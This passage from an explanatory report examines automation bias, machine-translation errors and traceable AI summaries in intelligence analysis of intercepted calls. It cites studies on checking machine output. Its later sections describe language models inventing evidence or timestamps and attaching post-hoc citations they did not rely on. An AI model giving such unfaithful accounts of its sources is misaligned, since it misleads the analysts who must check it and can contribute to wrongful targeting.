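The translation has already lost one possible meaning, because the ending *-o* in *yjibo* can mean "it" or "him". The man may be bringing a person, perhaps an uncle who needs a lift. The Arabic also leaves unclear whether the man would come himself or was talking about somebody else. An English sentence that uses "he" twice keeps this ambiguity, but a reader can easily miss it.

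The summary drops "maybe", changes "if" to "when", and no longer shows that the woman was repeating what someone had told her. If the road has an even chance of opening, and the man would come on half the days when it is open, the chance of a delivery is

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

and that assumes the woman repeated his words correctly. An analyst who reads "will bring" would expect a delivery almost every time.

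The two texts also lead to different conclusions if nobody comes. Someone who has read the translation can put it down to a closed road and see nothing suspicious. Someone who has read only the summary may wonder whether the man changed his plans because he knew he was under surveillance.

By the last stage, one uncertain visit has become an occupation. Peters and Chin-Yee counted the same change of scope in medical summaries. Here it matters more than the lost "maybe", because American target development depends on what a person does for the enemy. As with the reports of children in Uruzgan, each step can look acceptable beside the one before it. "Courier" is a loose but understandable description of a man who will bring an item. The mismatch is obvious only to someone who compares the file entry with the woman's sentence.

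A file entry could keep the qualifications without becoming much longer: "Woman says an unidentified man told her he may bring something, or someone, if the road is open." That entry would be a good reason to look for more intelligence, but a very poor reason to put the man on a target list.

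## Experiments on how people check machine output

An analyst who reads the summary "Courier. Delivers items by road." can discover the mistake only by going back to the intercepted conversation between the woman and her sister. Psychologists have studied how well people check a machine's answers since the 1990s. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag.

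The definition covers two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong output, as when an analyst opens a target folder because a summary wrongly contains the word "bomb". An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a summary describes a call as family news and nobody listens to the part about an ambush.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) reports the best-known early experiment. Eighty student volunteers used a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and the others had only the instruments. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those without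 it.

### Bias, belief and reasonable trust

An analyst can accept a bad summary for reasons other than automation bias. One is confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence that fits what one already believes, whoever supplies it. In 1964, NSA staff explained away messages that contradicted the supposed attack in the Gulf of Tonkin, though no program had told them the attack happened. An analyst who already suspects the brother may accept the word "bomb" from a linguist as readily as from software.

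Trusting a machine can also be reasonable and still lead to a mistake. Suppose a translation program gets 95 of 100 sentences right, and an analyst who guesses from the context gets 70. An analyst who always follows the program will accept five wrong sentences in every hundred but still do much better than one who overrules it by guessing. To prove bias, an experimenter therefore has to show that people relied on the machine more than its record justified, or ignored contrary evidence they could see, and not just that they accepted a wrong output.

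Researchers can isolate the effect of the machine by giving people the same advice and changing only its supposed source. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten or seven seconds to identify each partly hidden aircraft.

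Participants gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers told them that the recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser had either completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

Horowitz and Kahn measured participants' background in AI by combining what they knew about it, how much they had heard about it and whether they had used it. After AI advice, the predicted chance that a participant would switch was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by a technology but too little to see its limits. If they are right, a one-hour introduction to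 a new summarizing tool could make skeptical analysts too trusting.

But switching answers was not necessarily a mistake. Participants had answered an average of only 2.65 of the five practice questions correctly, close to chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The researchers also made the advice right or wrong at random, so an adviser with "extensive testing" was no more accurate than an untested one. Participants who believed the description were misled by the experimenters rather than by a bias toward machines. Participants also showed no general preference for machines. They switched most often for a well-tested human, and favored the AI only when both advisers were still in testing.

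### Officer cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | Young adults, 2022 | Cadets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 52% | 77% |
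| Switched after AI advice / human advice | 12.1% / 11.1% | 6.5% / 6.1% |
| Switched for a well-tested adviser / one still in testing | 11.7% / 11.4% | 8.5% / 4.6% |
| Predicted chance of following wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row covers only easy rounds in which the AI was wrong and participants could see enough of the aircraft to know it. Its figures are adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, so the cadets' greater skill at identifying aircraft probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The cadets also considered how much testing the adviser had undergone, which the young adults hardly did. Calling the adviser an "AI" made almost no difference in either group, so a large part of what researchers call automation bias in such experiments may be an ordinary willingness to take advice.

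These results are fairly encouraging for armies, but fewer than half of the cadets the researchers contacted completed the survey, and chatbots came into everyday use during the three years between the surveys. The experiment can't show that training made the difference, because West Point also selects its students. It also measured only errors of commission, since participants had no chance to miss something the machine had failed to mention.

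Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure looks inflated because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who were already right had nothing to change, so they shouldn't count as having rejected the advice. An AI gave the advice in four of nine conditions, so 702 people in five easy rounds would produce about 1,560 trials with AI advice in total, close to the paper's count of 1,592.

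People sometimes distrust a machine that is right. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. An analyst reviewing intercepts could make the same kind of mistake by dismissing an accurate summary in which a suspect says that his children are in the house.

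### Time pressure and effort

Analysts often work in a hurry, but the evidence is unclear on whether hurry makes people accept more bad output. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue, with and without time pressure, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, the experts moved their estimates across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38, or about 7% of the 560.

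Time pressure didn't change that 7%, but it made the experts' estimates less accurate when they followed bad advice. The sample was too small for the planned statistical tests, so these results are only descriptive. The finding about accuracy is also hard to apply to summaries, because writing "bomb" for "pump" can't be slightly or badly wrong in the way an estimate can.

The effort of correcting a mistake may matter as much as time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data using suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI more favorably. The Israeli system that puts the audio of a call one "extra step" away may have a similar effect, though nobody has published a test of it.

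Professionals may check machine output better than volunteers with nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where workers earn more by finishing quickly. Studies in which experts did tasks close to their real work found much weaker evidence of bias, and these included all four that found none.

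That is a good reason not to apply results from students directly to intelligence officers. But the experts in such studies could usually judge the evidence directly, as a pathologist can by examining tissue. An intelligence analyst may know a province's militias well but not understand the language spoken in the call.

### Readers who can't read the original

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. They helped an imaginary Spanish speaker find something she had lost. Each of her messages described a place in the museum. Visitors read the message in Spanish and in an English translation, then chose which of two pictures showed the place.

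One message was *Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas* ("I stepped on letters and signs in many languages"), but visitors saw the English version "Write letters and signs of many languages." The correct picture showed a floor covered with characters, and the wrong one showed a wall where people had stuck handwritten notes. A visitor who trusted the English would choose the wall.

Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changes in meaning. The 63 visitors with no Spanish noticed neither, although English speakers in an earlier check had been able to spot the clumsy sentences. Misleading translations also made visitors with little or no Spanish choose the wrong picture more often. Many of them relied on the translation without assuming it was right, because they had no way to judge it and no other information. An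 analyst with one machine translation and a deadline is in a similar position.

The visitors learned after each choice whether it was correct, and being misled made people reconsider how they would use the tool in future. Analysts rarely get this feedback. If a bad translation leads to a strike, the report may still describe the dead man as a courier, and if it leads to nothing, the analyst may never hear about it.

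Readers find a wrong translation more convincing when it is fluent. A small pilot study with 89 usable responses, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), found that awkward sentences damaged readers' trust more than fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. Marianna Martindale's dissertation, *When Good MT Goes Bad*, looked at why readers who don't know the source language believe a translation. Fluency explained most of their judgments, and plausibility explained some of the rest. Judging a translation by its plausibility allows confirmation bias, because "he's coming with the bomb" is more plausible to someone who has just read a file on the brother's militia connections.

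Fluent text can also mislead people about how well they have understood something. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites recent work in which people who used a language model for office tasks felt they understood the material well but learned the least. A machine summary of a bad recording can read as smoothly as a summary of a good one, so readers lose the warning that awkward older translations gave them.

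### Checking by translating back

People who send someone a translation of their own writing often check it by back-translation. They have a program translate it back into the original language, and they compare the result with what they wrote.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested whether 65 American physicians who knew no Chinese could detect harmful machine translations. The physicians saw 28 English sentences from emergency department discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. They first decided without help, and then one group received back-translations while the other received labels from a program that estimates translation quality, such as "retains most of the meaning of the source".

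The quality labels helped more overall. A score that rewards confident right decisions and penalizes confident wrong ones rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation. Back-translation was much better at exposing dangerous errors, however. For one faulty sentence about the doses of two antibiotics, 94% of the physicians with a back-translation correctly refused to hand it over, compared with 53% of those with a quality label. The program had given its best label to two of the nine translations that could cause moderate or greater harm.

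Earlier evidence about back-translation was less favorable. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (2022) describes an experiment in which back-translation increased users' trust in translations but did not help them notice poor ones.

Back-translation can hide an error because the second program may undo the first one's mistake. Suppose a physician writes "Take one tablet once a day", and the first program leaves the word "once" in the Spanish text, where it means "eleven". Translated back, the sentence again reads "Take one tablet once a day", so the physician sees a perfect match. Back-translation can also make a good translation look bad if the second program introduces a mistake.

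Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared back-translation with three other aids. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbor. Half of the 20 translations were safe. Participants decided once without help and again with one of these aids:

| Aid | Right decisions with the aid | Right decisions changed to wrong | Wrong decisions left or made no better |
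|---|---|---|---|
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Explanation by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |

To make the table of questions, a program wrote questions about the English original, such as how long to isolate, and answered each one twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. Different answers suggested a mistake. The table was clearly better than the highlights and the explanations, but its lead over back-translation could be due to chance. The highlights marked words in Spanish, which these readers couldn't understand.

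The language model's explanations led participants to abandon right decisions more often than the other aids did, yet participants rated them just as helpful as the table. An army that chose the aid its analysts liked best could easily choose badly. With every aid, participants were more likely to keep a wrong first decision than to abandon a right one. This is better evidence of distrust than the cadets' 45%.

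These results don't transfer directly to intercepts, because the physicians and English speakers in the two experiments knew the language of the original, while an analyst knows only the language of the translation. An analyst who can't read the original Arabic or Spanish can't read a back-translation into it either. Ki and colleagues say that it would not suit such readers.

Software could instead compare the original foreign text with the back-translation, but it would miss the most important mistake, the one about the brother's pump. The program translates *bomba* as "bomb", and another program translates "bomb" back as *bomba*, which matches the original exactly. A table of questions built on the back-translation would fail in the same way.

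### Intelligence analysts with a second translation

A second, independent translation into the analyst's own language avoids this problem. Martindale and Carpuat (2025) tested the idea in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs* with 26 working analysts from a US intelligence agency. All had at least three months' experience using machine translation to sort foreign-language material, and knew little or no Persian.

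The analysts read translated comments from Iranian news sites about the war in Ukraine, Hezbollah and the Islamic State. For each comment, they decided whether it was relevant, which side or organization it concerned, and whether the writer approved of that side or organization. Two Persian linguists determined the correct answers from the original comments. The analysts also did some tasks with translations from an old dictionary-based program.

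The 12 analysts who had only one modern translation identified the subject correctly in nearly 80% of cases and the writer's attitude in 70.5%. Everyday results may be better, because the researchers chose conversations with some misleading translations. But accuracy about attitudes differed by only 4.8 percentage points between the good translations and the misleading ones. Short, informal remarks without much context, which are common in intercepted calls, seem to be hard to interpret even in decent English.

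A second modern translation significantly improved the analysts' judgments of relevance. The dictionary-based program helped them identify whom a comment was about. Its English is poor, but every word it prints comes from a particular word in the original, and where a word has two meanings it prints both, as in "who/when" for one Persian word. A Spanish version would presumably print "pump/bomb", and an analyst who saw that would know which word to ask a linguist about. The analysts also liked having several translations.

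This experiment is the closest to a nominating analyst's work, but its analysts were sorting material for human translators, who would catch many mistakes before anyone wrote a report. They were also reading translations of written text, not summaries of speech. If a speech recognizer transcribes *jueves* (Thursday) as *jefe* (boss), two translation programs will both translate the wrong word, and their agreement will make the error look correct. An analyst would also need a second recognizer. Martindale and Carpuat had a similar concern about translation, so they chose two modern systems with substantially different training data to make it less likely that both would add the same false content.

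### A million calls

When few calls concern what a service is looking for, most of a program's reports can be false, as with the queries about weapons. Reviewers can remove some of the false ones, but how much this helps depends on how well they check. Suppose an intelligence service collects 1,000,000 calls, of which 1,000 concern an attack. Software flags 90% of those 1,000 calls and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000. That gives 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so

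900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

of the flags are right, and about eleven of every twelve are wrong.

Now add a reviewer who keeps 95% of the correct flags and removes 80% of the false ones. The share of correct flags becomes

(900 × 0.95) / (900 × 0.95 + 9,990 × 0.20) ≈ 30%

These numbers are invented, like those in the table, which adds two less successful reviewers:

| Reviewer | Correct flags left | False flags left | Share that are right | Attack calls missed in all |
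|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 100 |
| Keeps 95% of correct flags, removes 80% of false ones | 855 | 1,998 | 30% | 145 |
| Keeps 95%, removes 50% | 855 | 4,995 | 15% | 145 |
| Keeps 60%, removes 95% | 540 | 500 | 52% | 460 |

The reviewer in the third row trusts the software too much, and about six of every seven calls on his final list are harmless. The reviewer in the last row has seen so many false alarms that he dismisses almost everything. He has thrown away 360 warnings of an attack, even though his list looks the best. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using an aid properly, so a program that raises eleven false alarms for every correct one may well produce reviewers like him.

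A second reviewer with the same skill as the first could raise the share from 30% to about 67% if the two make their mistakes independently. If both read the same bad translation, they will tend to approve the same false flags, and the second review adds very little. A linguist who listens to the recording is a more useful second reviewer than another analyst who reads the English text.

Reviewers who check only flagged calls cannot find the 100 attack calls that the software never flagged. Those calls are mixed in with 989,010 other unflagged calls, so only about one unflagged call in 9,900 concerns an attack. A linguist who listened to 1,000 unflagged calls at random would have about a 10% chance of hearing even one. Errors of omission are therefore very hard to measure by sampling, and a service could go for months without evidence that it was making any.

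### Getting people to check

Telling people that they are responsible doesn't seem to be enough to make them check machine output. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots in a simulator with automated systems that sometimes failed, and made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said that they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation against other information, and made fewer errors. The feeling may not have caused the checking, since careful people are likely both to feel accountable and to check.

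The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing information they had expected but that wasn't there. An officer who sincerely recalls listening to a call before nominating a target could be wrong in the same way, so a record of when somebody played the audio would be better evidence than the officer's memory.

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer has more support. *Trusting the Tool* reports that it reduces over-reliance. A linguist could listen to a call and write one line about it before opening the machine summary. Listening takes as long as the call, so a service might reserve this step for calls that support a nomination. An analyst who doesn't know the language could instead write down what the drone footage shows before he reads the word "bomb" in the summary, which would make him less likely to take a metal cylinder for a bomb.

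Some of the cadets, the pathologists and the participants with COVID-19 guidance abandoned a right answer for a wrong one after seeing the machine's output, even though they had all given their own answer first. Analysts who see the output before forming an opinion may do worse than these experiments suggest.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is much easier than doing the whole task alone. A paragraph on why the program identified the caller as a courier probably wouldn't help a reviewer, but four seconds of audio containing the word *bomba* would help one who speaks Spanish.

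Better software may make people worse at finding the errors that remain. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review that found more automation errors among people whose aid was constantly accurate than among those whose aid varied. Someone who has checked 200 good summaries in a row has little reason to expect a bad one. Airport security services deal with a similar problem by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary luggage. An army could put summaries with known errors into its reviewers' queue, tell them afterwards which ones they missed, and find out whether they remove 80% of the false flags or only 50%.

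## Linking claims in a summary to the source audio

Traceability is the ability to go from a claim in a summary to the exact stretch of source audio that is meant to support it. For example, a reviewer can hear the brother say *bomba* only if the software has kept track of where he says it. To make this possible, engineers have to attach a time to every word of the transcript, carry those times through the translation, and connect each claim in the summary to the right words.

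### From a word to a place in the recording

A forced aligner takes a recording and its transcript and estimates when each word starts and ends. It calculates how well each short slice of the recording matches each speech sound, then finds the best way to fit the words, in order, to the recording. It doesn't check whether the transcript is correct. If the recognizer wrote *jefe* (boss) where the brother said *jueves* (Thursday), the aligner will still place *jefe* at roughly the right moment. This is useful because a linguist who clicks on *jefe* will hear *jueves*.

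*FA-Bench* (Chu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared word times from 21 open models and nine commercial services with boundaries marked by hand in English recordings. Whisper's times were about 150 milliseconds early. A separate aligner working from another recognizer's transcript was off by an average of 22 milliseconds on clean read speech and 34 on noisy conversation, counting only correctly recognized words. In *Where Words Begin and End* (2026), training Whisper on human-marked boundaries reduced its average error from 41 milliseconds to about 10.

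A listener would hardly notice these errors, because the player can start two seconds early, but rare large errors matter more. *Tradition or Innovation* (2024) tested an aligner called WhisperX on conversations and found a median error of 30 milliseconds but an average of more than 11 seconds, so the aligner must have placed a few words very far from where they were spoken. A link to one of those words would play a different part of the call, and an analyst who doesn't know the language might not notice.

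The software also has to label the speakers. This is easy if the service records the two ends of a call separately. Otherwise a program groups stretches of speech by voice and can attribute one speaker's words to another. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* points out that a summarizer can compensate for some errors in words and speaker labels. A summary can therefore be right where the transcript is wrong, and a reader who follows its links may find text that doesn't match. The researchers left the times out of the transcripts they gave the summarizer because it didn't need them. Designers of an intercept system would have to keep the times, or at least number each utterance.

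Translation adds another step. In *Word Level Timestamp Generation for Automatic Speech Recognition and Translation*, Hu, Puvvada and colleagues (2025) first aligned the speech with its transcript. A second program then matched each translated word with a word in the transcript and copied its timestamps. Translation can change the word order. In one example, the verb came last in the German translation, but its timestamps pointed to an earlier moment in the English recording.

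Hu and colleagues used these alignments to train a single model that writes a translation together with its times. The average error was about 0.2 seconds, though it exceeded 0.3 seconds for German to English. The model's translations also got worse, by an average of 4.4 BLEU points. A service could avoid that loss by keeping its existing translator and running the two alignment programs afterwards. These results are weak evidence about Palestinian Arabic because all the languages tested were European and the reference times came from an automatic alignment.

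### From a claim to its evidence

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) linked AI summaries to doctors' notes with three requests to GPT-4. The model wrote a summary, split it into small claims, and matched each claim with a passage in the note. Medical experts found 129 of 159 links completely correct. Another 18 had slight differences in meaning, and 12 were wrong, largely because the summary contained something the note did not.

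A model asked to supply evidence for its claims can invent it. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) avoids this by numbering every source sentence. The model returns the numbers of the sentences it selects, along with a summary of them, and the software discards any number that doesn't exist. The selected sentences are therefore always real, though they may not support the claim. The same method would suit audio, because *Listen First, Then Answer* (2026) found that a speech model made up timestamps before the researchers trained it to give accurate ones. If each timed utterance in a call were numbered, every valid number would lead to a real part of the call.

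Another model then checks whether the passage supports the claim. The rules in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), written for summaries of meetings, would suit intercepts well. A claim fails if it attributes a statement to the wrong speaker or is more specific than the transcript, so "around 25 euros" doesn't support "exactly 25 euros". Such checks may work less well in Arabic. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), an automatic judge scored 85.5 on Spanish texts and 74.6 on Arabic texts from the same collection.

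For the call about the pump, the whole process might produce the following (the times are invented):

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Time the words | *a lo mejor* at 41.6 seconds, *jueves* at 42.6, *bomba* at 43.3 |
| Label the speaker | The man who placed the call |
| Match the translation | "maybe" with *a lo mejor*, "pump" with *bomba* |
| Split the summary | Claim: "A man will bring a pump on Thursday." |
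| Find the evidence | The full sentence, from 41.0 to 45.2 seconds |
| Check the support | Not supported, because the caller said "maybe" and "if" |
| Create the link | Plays from 39 to 47 seconds |

### Citations that the model did not use

Some systems write each sentence together with its citation. Others finish the text first and then look for passages that fit, as Kambhamettu and colleagues did. A citation added afterwards may support a sentence that the model wrote for another reason. Suppose a chatbot has read an old file about the brother's militia friends and writes "bomb" because of it. If it then searches for evidence and attaches the sentence with *bomba*, the link looks convincing even though the idea came from the file.

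*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a correct citation, whose passage supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose passage the model relied on. It uses the term post-rationalization for citing a supporting passage that the model did not rely on. A correct citation is enough for an analyst checking whether a speaker mentioned a pump, but finding out why the system keeps writing "bomb" requires a faithful one.

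Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) compared citing sources while writing with adding citations afterwards in the ALCE benchmark paper, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. When ChatGPT read five passages and cited them as it wrote, the citations fully supported 73.6% of its statements. When it answered from memory and a search program then added the best-matching passages, the figure was 26.7%. This comparison exaggerates the difference for intercepts, because a summarizer has read the call even when links are added afterwards.

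Citing sources while writing doesn't guarantee faithful citations either. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had a small model answer questions from five numbered passages, then copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the original article was still among the passages.

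On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the planted words moved 9% to 15% of the citations, and on a set based on web pages they moved about 3%. These figures show how easily matching words can attract a citation. The researchers treat them as rates of unfaithful citation, but the original citations may have been faithful. Three models trained with rewards for correct answers did no better than the model they came from. All four were small, with seven billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Intercepts contain a lot of repeated wording, so a chatbot that searches hundreds of calls mentioning the depot could easily cite the wrong one.

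Designers can reduce the problem by having the system choose its evidence before writing. *TRACER* (2026) trains a model to record the evidence for each sentence as it writes, and reports that this improves traceability. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) describes work on summaries for analysts at a summer program run by the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences in North Carolina. An extraction program copied the most important sentences from a document, and GPT-3.5 only paraphrased them. Analysts then judged whether automatically chosen passages supported each summary sentence.

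The passages fully supported at least 74% of the sentences in the paraphrased summaries of news and cyber threat reports, but only 58.9% for a disaster collection that included social media posts, which are closer to phone conversations. GPT-3.5's summaries of the full documents did worse on all three collections. But the comparison favored the paraphrases, because the program could choose their evidence from the short extract, which was typically only about five sentences long on the news collection. The two methods covered roughly the same content, so the paraphrases seemed to be easier to trace without losing much information. The work dates from 2023 and used written text, so nobody knows how much of the advantage would remain with a current model and a noisy call.

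### Scoring the links

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that researchers still use. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support:

Recall = fully supported statements / statements that need support

Citation precision is the share of citations that help:

Precision = (T_full + T_partial) / N

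N is the number of citations. T_full is the number of citations that support their whole statement. T_partial is the number that support only part of their statement, where the statement's citations together support all of it but no single citation does.

Here is an invented summary of the call between Luis and Marco, with links to five parts of the recording. In part A, Luis says he drove Daniel to the clinic on Friday. In B, Marco says he is collecting a parcel from Pablo, and in C he says he will be at the depot on Saturday. In D, he asks Luis to keep quiet about the parcel because it is their mother's birthday present. In E, Luis says that Pablo owes him fifty euros.

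| Sentence in the summary | Links | Fully supported? | Links that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luis drove Daniel to the clinic on Friday. | A | Yes | A |
| Marco will collect a parcel from Pablo at the depot on Saturday. | B, C | Yes, by both together | B, C |
| He asked Luis to keep it secret. | D, E | Yes, by D | D |
| Pablo owes Marco fifty euros. | E | No, he owes Luis | None |
| Daniel is ill. | None | No | None |

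Three of five sentences have full support, so recall is 60%. Four of six links count, so precision is about 67%. The usual combined score, F1, is

2 × 0.60 × 0.67 / (0.60 + 0.67) ≈ 63%

Neither measure lowers the summary's score for leaving out the birthday present. But anyone who understands the language and follows the link to part D will hear Marco mention it. A link can expose an omission if the missing remark is close, in the recording, to something the summary includes.

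Liu and colleagues had people score four AI search engines in early 2023. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the engines' sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Gao and colleagues automated the scoring with an entailment checker. On questions that called for long explanations, even the best models' answers lacked complete support from their citations about half the time. Having ChatGPT summarize the passages before answering lowered citation recall, the share of sentences fully supported by their citations, from 73.6% to 68.9%, even though it could draw on ten passages instead of five. This is weak evidence that summaries made from other summaries are harder to link to their sources.

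Later models cite better. In *CiteEval* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.72 for citation quality and GPT-4o scored 0.90, on a scale that doesn't convert to the 2023 percentages. When *CiteEval* counted only statements with citations, the scores rose to 0.84 and 0.95, so part of the remaining problem was missing citations.

Audio and foreign languages make the task harder. A question in *ReListen* (2026) depends on 11 seconds of sound that begin 17 minutes into a 73-minute recording. *Sources of Truth* (2026) asked AI systems about mental health in seven languages and got an average of 12.3 sources per answer in English and 7.1 in Twi, a language of Ghana. ChatGPT gave no sources for a third of its Twi answers. That study counted sources without testing whether they supported the answers. No published study seems to have scored links from a summary in one language to phone speech in another,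 the kind of link an Israeli or American analyst would be using.

### Whether readers open the links

Most readers don't open most links. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Participants saw no citations, one or five, and some got web addresses taken at random from other people's questions. Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%.

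Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Valid citations increased trust more than random ones, but five citations increased it no more than one. An intercept summary with a link after every sentence could therefore seem more credible even if nobody opens the links. Participants who checked a citation trusted the answer less, but they may have checked because they already doubted it.

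Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even so, the students clicked on at most about 12% of the references for any system, and mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), 14 of 21 participants found that verifying cited answers meant extra work. None of the participants were choosing targets, and an analyst might be more careful. But academic peer reviewers, who are responsible for the quality of published research, also give little attention to checking citations, according to *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026). Some of them suggested checking the most important citations first.

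Links can greatly improve readers' judgment when the task requires them to check the source. Kambhamettu and colleagues gave 20 people medical notes with AI summaries and asked questions that they could answer only by noticing where the two disagreed. With links, participants answered 70% of the questions correctly, compared with 12.5% without, and took 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. Their confidence was about the same either way, so those without links didn't realize how badly they were doing.

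In that experiment, the note was already open beside the summary, and hovering over a claim highlighted the corresponding passage. Israeli analysts reportedly need an "extra step" to reach the audio, which probably discourages checking. The participants could also read the notes, but a link to 20 seconds of Arabic gives far less help to someone who doesn't know the language, and may simply make the claim look better supported.

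### Where the chain breaks

In intercept work, a link can fail even if the software that made it is accurate. Each remedy has a cost:

| Problem | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The service has deleted the audio | Save the call when an analyst first cites it | Longer storage of private conversations |
| Another unit holds the audio | Let the link play it from that unit's system | Access agreements, and delays if someone must approve each request |
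| The analyst isn't cleared to hear the recording | A cleared linguist listens and records a verdict | Linguists' time, and a verdict the analyst can't check |
| A claim draws on many calls | Link each part of the claim to its own call | Many more clips to play |
| The text is a summary of summaries | Save every version and trace the claim back through them | More computing and storage |
| The link opens a machine transcript | Play the sound beside the transcript | Engineers must keep the word times through every stage |
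| The listener doesn't know the dialect | Send the clip to someone who does | Waiting for the linguists in shortest supply |

Audio is cheap to store, since an hour takes up about 58 megabytes by the figures reported for Unit 8200's archive, and a ten-minute call needs less than 10. Saving the whole call is better than saving a clip, because a remark that clears somebody may come several minutes after the one the summary cites. But the service would then be keeping more private speech for longer, which raises legal and ethical problems that are harder to solve than storage.

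VeriTrail can trace claims that draw on many calls or pass through several summaries. Suppose software summarizes each call, then each day, then the week, and the weekly summary includes the claim that Marco collects parcels from Pablo every Saturday. VeriTrail saves every intermediate text and checks the claim against the daily summaries, then the call summaries, and finally the transcripts. If the daily summaries support the claim but the call summaries don't, the error probably entered when the software wrote the daily summaries. At each stage, VeriTrail judges the sentences it has selected as evidence together, because a claim about every Saturday may need support from several calls.

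Metropolitansky and Larson tested this on summaries of 22 books and on answers drawn from 1,479 news articles, and report that it detected unsupported claims better than the methods they compared it with. The method is demanding because a process can produce many intermediate texts, more than 100,000 in one case they studied. It also treats the original documents as correct. If those are machine transcripts, the program will trace "the boss is coming" back to *viene el jefe* and mark it as fully supported. Only someone who listens to the recording can find out that the brother said *jueves*. Tracing also wouldn't necessarily distinguish between two men named Daniel.

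A linguist's verdict also needs a label that describes the check and the linguist's confidence. For example, "checked against the audio by a speaker of Gaza dialect, who was sure of every word except the name" is much more informative than "checked by a linguist". Someone who learned standard Arabic may hear most of a Gaza call correctly and still miss the word that matters. A service could have two linguists transcribe the clip separately before they see the summary. This would also show how clear the word is, but it takes twice the time.

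### What the recording can settle

An analyst who doesn't know the language can still check much of a summary. He can see which claims have no link, and he can compare the summary with the full translation and notice that "if they open the road" has become "when the road opens". He can play the linked audio to find out whether the speakers were laughing and whether there is speech at that point or only ringing, which would expose some invented sentences. A second translation from an independent system may alert him to an ambiguous word. If the ship's cargo report had included links to its sources, its recipients could have made similar checks without language training. But the analyst can't confirm that the translation is right, and a raised voice in an unfamiliar language may mislead him about the speaker's mood.

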